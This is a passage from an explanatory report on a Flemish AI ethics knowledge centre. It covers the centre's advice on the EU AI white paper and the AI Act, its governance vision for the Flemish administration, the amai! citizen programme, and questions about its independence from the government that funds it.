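There is still a good case for starting with discussion. A company cannot write a sensible rule about private chatbot accounts until it knows why people use them, and an inspector would have trouble finding that out. *Introducing AI Blindspot* (2019) describes the original cards as "both a provocation and a tool", intended to stimulate deliberation. A small company with no ethics staff also can't realistically start by setting up an oversight body, but it can start with a free set of cards.

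What happens after the session then matters more than the choice of cards. The manufacturer's recruiters could agree not to put CVs into private accounts, but they would still need someone with a budget to approve a replacement. If that person attends and the team records who will do what by when, the team can check a few months later whether anything has changed.

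## Advice to governments and work with citizens

The Centre's guides help organisations follow existing rules. The Centre also gathers the views of experts, officials and citizens to try to influence policy that governments are still working on.

### The 2020 consultation on the AI white paper

The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, more than a year before it proposed the AI Act. It proposed an "ecosystem of excellence" to promote research and investment, and an "ecosystem of trust" that would become the legal framework. On 4 June, the Centre asked a panel of Flemish experts for their opinion of the white paper. The Centre's *European Commission AI white paper* (2020) sets out the eight resulting remarks.

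The Centre observed that the Commission had planned more and clearer actions for excellence than for trust. It asked for a roadmap that would cover ethics, social welfare and legislation as concretely as technological and economic development. It also wanted the Commission to use the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals to decide which innovation to support, whereas the white paper treated them as an additional requirement.

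The white paper's discussion of skills dealt mainly with students. The Centre added employees whose work would change because of automation, and officials who would have to judge whether an AI system complied with the law. It also wanted the public to know their rights and how to enforce them.

The Centre's most far-reaching remark was that the white paper implied an "untenable hierarchy of rights", in which privacy and data protection would be safeguarded against AI risks more than other rights. The Centre proposed specific requirements for every use of AI with a relevant impact on equality or fundamental rights.

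The Centre considered the broad definition of AI appropriate, but some representatives on the panel found it too broad. The remaining remarks concerned undefined terms, the unexplained exclusion of military AI, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which hit the whole EU hard only after the Commission published the paper.

Four years later the EU adopted the AI Act. It meets some of these wishes and not others:

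| The Centre's remark in 2020 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Define goals such as human dignity and social welfare | Defines 68 terms, but neither of these |
| Make the plans for trust as concrete as those for excellence | Sets duties, supervisors, fines and dates |
| Give workers and regulators the skills they need | Requires AI literacy among staff, and expertise in AI and fundamental rights at the authorities |
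| Explain the military exclusion and consider systems with both military and civilian uses | Keeps the exclusion, gives reasons for it in the recitals, and covers military systems when someone uses them for civilian purposes |
| Protect all fundamental rights equally | Aims to protect all of them, but reserves the strictest duties for listed uses |

The agreement on skills is only partial. AI literacy helps employees use a system well, but the Centre had also asked for retraining and "other ways of meaningful work" for people whose jobs change.

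The difference on fundamental rights matters more in practice. The Act's high-risk list includes software that sets premiums for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, although car insurance software can also put a group at a disadvantage. Under the Centre's proposal, the effect on people would have decided whether special requirements applied.

None of this shows that the Centre influenced the Act. The Commission received more than 1,200 contributions to its own consultation on the white paper, many of them on the same subjects, and the European Parliament and the member states then negotiated over the text for years.

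### A vision for the Flemish administration

The Centre's most recent advice to government is about how the Flemish administration should manage its own use of AI. After three audits, Audit Vlaanderen, the Flemish government's audit agency, had asked whether it was time for a vision, strategy and governance covering the whole administration.

On 23 October 2026 the Centre published the main points of such a vision. It worked on them with UNESCO's Ethics of AI team and the AI expertise centre of Digitaal Vlaanderen, the government's digital agency. The partners interviewed experts and held three interactive workshops. The European Commission's Technical Support Instrument, which helps member states carry out reforms, funded the work.

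The vision is part of a larger project that runs from 2024 to 2026. According to *AI-Ready Flemish Public Administration* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, the project uses UNESCO's method for assessing how ready an administration is for AI. It also aims to improve officials' skills, improve the technical infrastructure and help the administration apply the AI Act. The OECD lists the project as non-binding.

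The partners did not have to invent the principles. Digitaal Vlaanderen's *Principedocument Vlaamse AI-strategie* (2024) already contained six, which representatives of Flemish and local authorities had agreed on. AI in government has to be democratic, trustworthy, human-centred and sustainable, its users have to know what they are doing, and they have to handle data properly. For AI to count as trustworthy, an authority must apply eight conditions, inspired by the EU's ethics guidelines:

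- social and environmental well-being
- transparency and explainability
- accountability and contestability
- human control and oversight
- fairness, inclusion and non-discrimination
- lawfulness and compliance
- robustness and safety
- privacy and data protection.

The Centre's article also lists eight conditions, but it separates transparency from explainability and combines accountability with human control. The exact list is in the 2024 document.

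In the vision, the Centre and its partners make six points about turning these principles into practice:

1. Give your principles a backbone.
2. Build locally on a shared foundation.
3. Give AI governance the right weight at the right moment.
4. Governance is for life, not just for a moment.
5. With (great) AI comes (great) responsibility.
6. Keep humanity in the loop.

Several of these ideas build on earlier Flemish policy. *De Vlaamse AI-strategie* (Vanderhoydonks, 2024) presented a shared strategy under which each agency and local authority would draw up its own governance and roadmap. This arrangement makes sense because a road agency and a child welfare service face different risks but can use the same definition of fairness.

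Digitaal Vlaanderen had also described trustworthy AI as a continuous process, since systems operate in a changing environment. It wrote that human contact will sometimes have to take priority over the strengths of the technology, and that the exact balance between people and AI depends on the context.

### From a principle to a procedure

The point about a backbone is the most practical. The Centre asks which rules staff must follow, how an organisation can tell whether they do, and what it does if they don't. Its answer includes guidelines, procedures, responsibilities, awareness and monitoring.

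Suppose a Flemish agency uses AI to sort applications for a renovation grant, and a case handler makes the final decision. The condition of accountability and contestability requires that applicants be able to contest the outcome, but it doesn't specify what the letter to them should say.

A rule could require every rejection letter to mention the use of AI, give the main reasons for the decision and explain how to ask for a review. A different case handler would then reassess the file within thirty days without seeing the AI system's result, because they might otherwise just follow it.

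The head of the grants team could be responsible for the rule, but would need the authority to suspend the system, because someone who can only report a problem to the IT department cannot correct it. Digitaal Vlaanderen likewise expects each authority to make clear who is responsible for an AI application. Making the supplier responsible would not work, since the supplier doesn't decide on grants.

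For the check, an official from outside the team could examine fifty rejected files every three months to see whether the letters were complete, whether the reviews were on time and how often the reviews changed the decision. A high share of changed decisions would suggest a fault in the system or in how the team uses it. If almost nobody asked for a review, the official should also find out whether applicants had understood the letter.

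The agency also has to decide in advance what to do if the check reveals a problem. It could, for example, reassess the earlier rejections and return to manual sorting until it has found the cause.

All this takes staff time, which is a good reason to give governance "the right weight". A tool that tidies minutes of internal meetings, for example, hardly needs a quarterly sample. The Centre had already worked on such procedures for organisations in general. With the Brussels institute FARI, it made ALLY, a guide that Maccarini describes as help in developing and carrying out a governance strategy for trustworthy AI.

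### Support for local authorities

Cities and municipalities often have fewer specialists than the Flemish administration. According to an overview by the Vlaamse overheid (the Flemish government), the Centre offers them assessment tools, publications, training, a learning network and guidance on ethics during a project. The Centre also organises a course with VVSG, the association of Flemish cities and municipalities.

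At an event for local authorities in January 2024, the Centre had participants devise AI solutions for local problems. Kenniscentrum Data en Maatschappij's *Co-creatiesessie* (2024) contains the questions they started from, including how to make digital public services more accessible so that digitalisation does not exclude people, and how to process permit applications faster and with less repetitive work. One advantage of starting from a problem is that participants may find they don't need AI to solve it.

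Training officials is still a task for several organisations. VVSG's *Artificiële intelligentie in het lokaal bestuur* notes that the AI literacy duty also applies to public bodies, and refers them to a framework by Digitaal Vlaanderen's expertise centre. This is close to the Centre's 2020 request that officials have the skills to assess AI systems.

### Following policy

In a profile published by CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, the Centre says it monitors Flemish, Belgian and European policy and legislation and follows public attitudes to AI. It uses what it learns in its annual plan.

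The overview for local authorities lists a policy monitor (*Beleidsmonitor*). The Centre also publishes explainers and organises sessions when important rules change. For example, its Dutch timeline of the AI Act came out within about a month of the Digital Omnibus. On 2 December the Centre put online the presentations from its three sessions at the Flanders AI Forum, whose themes included legislation.

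The Centre therefore keeps up to date with EU law. These examples are weaker evidence of how closely it follows Flemish and Belgian decisions, which may matter just as much to a municipality.

### Who should supervise AI in Belgium

The AI Act requires every member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority to check AI systems on the market and in use. Belgium has to decide how to do this when the federal government is responsible for product safety and the Flemish Community runs Dutch-language education.

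A single supervisor would be easier for companies and citizens to find and could bring scarce technical staff together. Existing supervisors, however, know their own sectors and already have contacts there. The Act also normally assigns AI in products such as medical devices to the authorities that already supervise those products, and banks' AI to the financial supervisors.

The Centre helped open this debate to others. The programme VUB published for the Centre's fifth-anniversary event lists a session called "How should we organise supervision on AI in Belgium". It is unclear from the programme which solution the Centre preferred, if any. It is also uncertain how Belgium had divided supervision by December 2026.

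### How amai! involves citizens

The Centre runs the amai! programme (Flemish slang for "oh my!") with Scivil, the Flemish knowledge centre for citizen science. The programme asks people with no previous knowledge of AI or interest in it what AI could do for their daily lives.

Duerinckx, Veeckman and colleagues (2024), in *Co-creating Artificial Intelligence*, describe three rounds of the programme between 2021 and 2024. Each round had four phases:

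1. Citizens submitted ideas online or at events such as science festivals.
2. Citizens, civil society organisations, AI professionals and policymakers worked the ideas out in workshops. The second round skipped these workshops and attracted few proposals.
3. Partnerships applied for funding to carry out a project based on one or more ideas. Experts made a first selection, and citizens voted on what remained.
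4. The winners developed their projects with help from citizens, who collected data, for example, or gave feedback.

Sixteen similar ideas about litter, for instance, led to a project that uses drones and image recognition to map it.

Citizens submitted 988 ideas in total, and amai! funded 14 projects. Face-to-face contact worked much better than online activities. People often feared that their idea was silly, and a conversation about their own interests helped them more than an explanation of the technology.

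Project proposals rose from nine in the second round to 33 in the third. By then the organisers had raised the maximum grant from €75,000 to €125,000, allowed two years instead of one, and given applicants feedback on a first version. The number of voters grew from 2,455 to 8,026, partly because more candidates promoted their own projects and a national newspaper took part.

### The citizen jury and its choices

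To keep the public vote from turning into a popularity contest, the organisers required everyone to vote for three proposals, so that people could not support only the project of someone they knew. In the third round they added a jury of 15 citizens, which gave proposals that had lost the public vote another chance.

The jury met on two Saturdays. On the first, its members chose their criteria, listened to the applicants, asked questions and scored each proposal. On the second, they discussed the proposals' strengths and weaknesses and agreed on a ranking of the five with the greatest social impact. The top-ranked proposal received funding.

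The vote and the jury together produced five projects in that round:

- monitoring bees, to find out why they die in winter
- explaining medical reports in plain language
- a route planner for people with a visual impairment
- a search function for a Flemish Sign Language dictionary that works with video
- a conversation partner for pupils who are learning Dutch.

Projects for schools did especially well with both voters and jurors. Over the three rounds, four of the five projects under the theme "work" were about schools. The programme has therefore funded little on how AI affects employees in other workplaces, a subject the Centre covers in much of its other work.

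The jury had seven men and eight women, but too few people under 35 or with little education. Of the 56 applicants, 68% were over 50 and 61% had a higher education degree. Duerinckx and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance probably influenced the discussions. They include the Centre's coordinator and several Scivil staff, so the article is the organisers' own account. They are frank about such problems, but an outside evaluator might have asked different questions.

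One such question is whether citizens can say no to AI. Someone asked how AI can benefit daily life may find it hard to answer that a school or hospital should do without it. The organisers did hold four workshops in which 118 citizens discussed their concerns and the conditions they would set for AI. They admit that people struggle to think of ideas and risks at the same time, and that short conversations at festivals focus on ideas.

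### amai! in 2026

The programme has since changed. Its website now has a page for a citizen panel (*burgerpanel*) and another called "The 8 AI innovations of 2026", but it is unclear from the titles whether the panel chose the eight innovations or was asked to discuss them. The jury's ranking is still the clearest example of citizens making a choice.

With a newer grant, the Impactbooster, amai! supports AI projects that already receive a Flemish subsidy. They can get up to €30,000 to involve citizens, and the programme selects at most five projects a year. Citizens must demonstrably influence the project, for example by helping to decide on its design or by testing a prototype, so publicity alone does not qualify.

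By bringing amai! into these projects, the Impactbooster could improve the Centre's weak contact with the researchers and companies funded under other parts of the Flemish AI plan. But citizens who join a project that is already funded have less say over its purpose than those who submitted the first ideas.

The organisers have also tried to reach people who were missing from the jury. Media & Learning's *Amai! Inclusive AI Education for the Digitally Vulnerable* describes work with teachers of adults with low literacy. The teachers wanted to learn more about AI and to teach their students about privacy, deepfakes and phishing. They also thought AI could be useful as a language or writing assistant.

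Keeping projects going after the grant ends remains a problem. *From Idea to Impact* (Duerinckx, Bers and colleagues, 2026) mentions the difficulty of finding further funding, keeping partners involved and giving the results a permanent place in policy or practice. A route planner that disappears after two years has little lasting value for its users, even if thousands of people voted for it.

### Surveys of Flemish attitudes

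The Centre's original tasks included a yearly survey of how far citizens accept and trust AI. The amai! programme also ran its own large survey, which Duerinckx and colleagues used to describe the people they most wanted to reach. They call this group "societal implementers", people who care about social issues and are willing to think about new applications. Most are middle-aged, 56.5% are women, and their education ranges from low to high.

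The same survey supports the observation that many people use AI without realising it. Respondents saw benefits such as more free time and less dangerous or repetitive work. These answers help amai! choose its subjects, but they do not show whether its activities have changed anyone's opinion. To find that out, the organisers would have to question participants before and after the activities, or compare them with similar people who did not take part.

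### Independence from the Flemish government

The Flemish government pays for the Centre and is also one of the bodies it advises. That can make it harder for the Centre to tell the government that a policy is wrong, or that an agency should not use AI for a certain task. The risk is greater because the Flemish AI plan is meant to speed up AI adoption.

This purpose also affects the work with citizens. Scivil and the Centre run amai! on behalf of the government, according to Opgroeien (2024), the Flemish agency for children and families. VUB's project description *AMAI!4* describes amai!'s general aim as increasing public support for AI in Flanders. Informing people and asking for their ideas can serve that aim, but so can avoiding their objections. An organisation with this aim is not the most obvious choice to measure how much citizens trust AI.

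There are other signs that the Centre is close to government. Computable reported that when the Flemish economy minister Hilde Crevits and her Dutch colleague Mona Keijzer agreed to cooperate on AI, they named the Centre's research groups among those that could coordinate their activities more, and that the ministers would make sure this happened. In *Vacature jobstudent*, a 2026 job advertisement, the Centre names business and policymakers as its target groups but not citizens, although it was recruiting for amai! as well.

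Some arrangements protect the Centre's independence. Its researchers work for three universities, where they have academic freedom and colleagues who can criticise their work. The EU funded the governance vision, although Digitaal Vlaanderen helped write it and the vision concerned its own field. Staff of the Centre and Scivil who have no other role in the Impactbooster assess its applications, so the people who advise applicants do not judge them, but the advisers and assessors still have the same employers.

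The Centre's steering group could further protect its independence, although most of the group's members also sat on the plan's general steering group. The summary of the 2023 evaluation contains no finding on the Centre's independence.

No published criticism of that independence has come to light, nor has any example of the government suppressing or changing the Centre's advice. This is only weak reassurance, because advice that a researcher decides not to give leaves no trace. The Centre openly criticised the European Commission in 2020, but the Commission was not its main funder. It also scheduled a panel discussion on the future of the Flemish AI plan for its anniversary event.

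If the Centre published its advice to the Flemish government alongside the government's response, outsiders could see how often the two disagree. The new covenant with the department could also guarantee the Centre's right to publish advice the minister dislikes.
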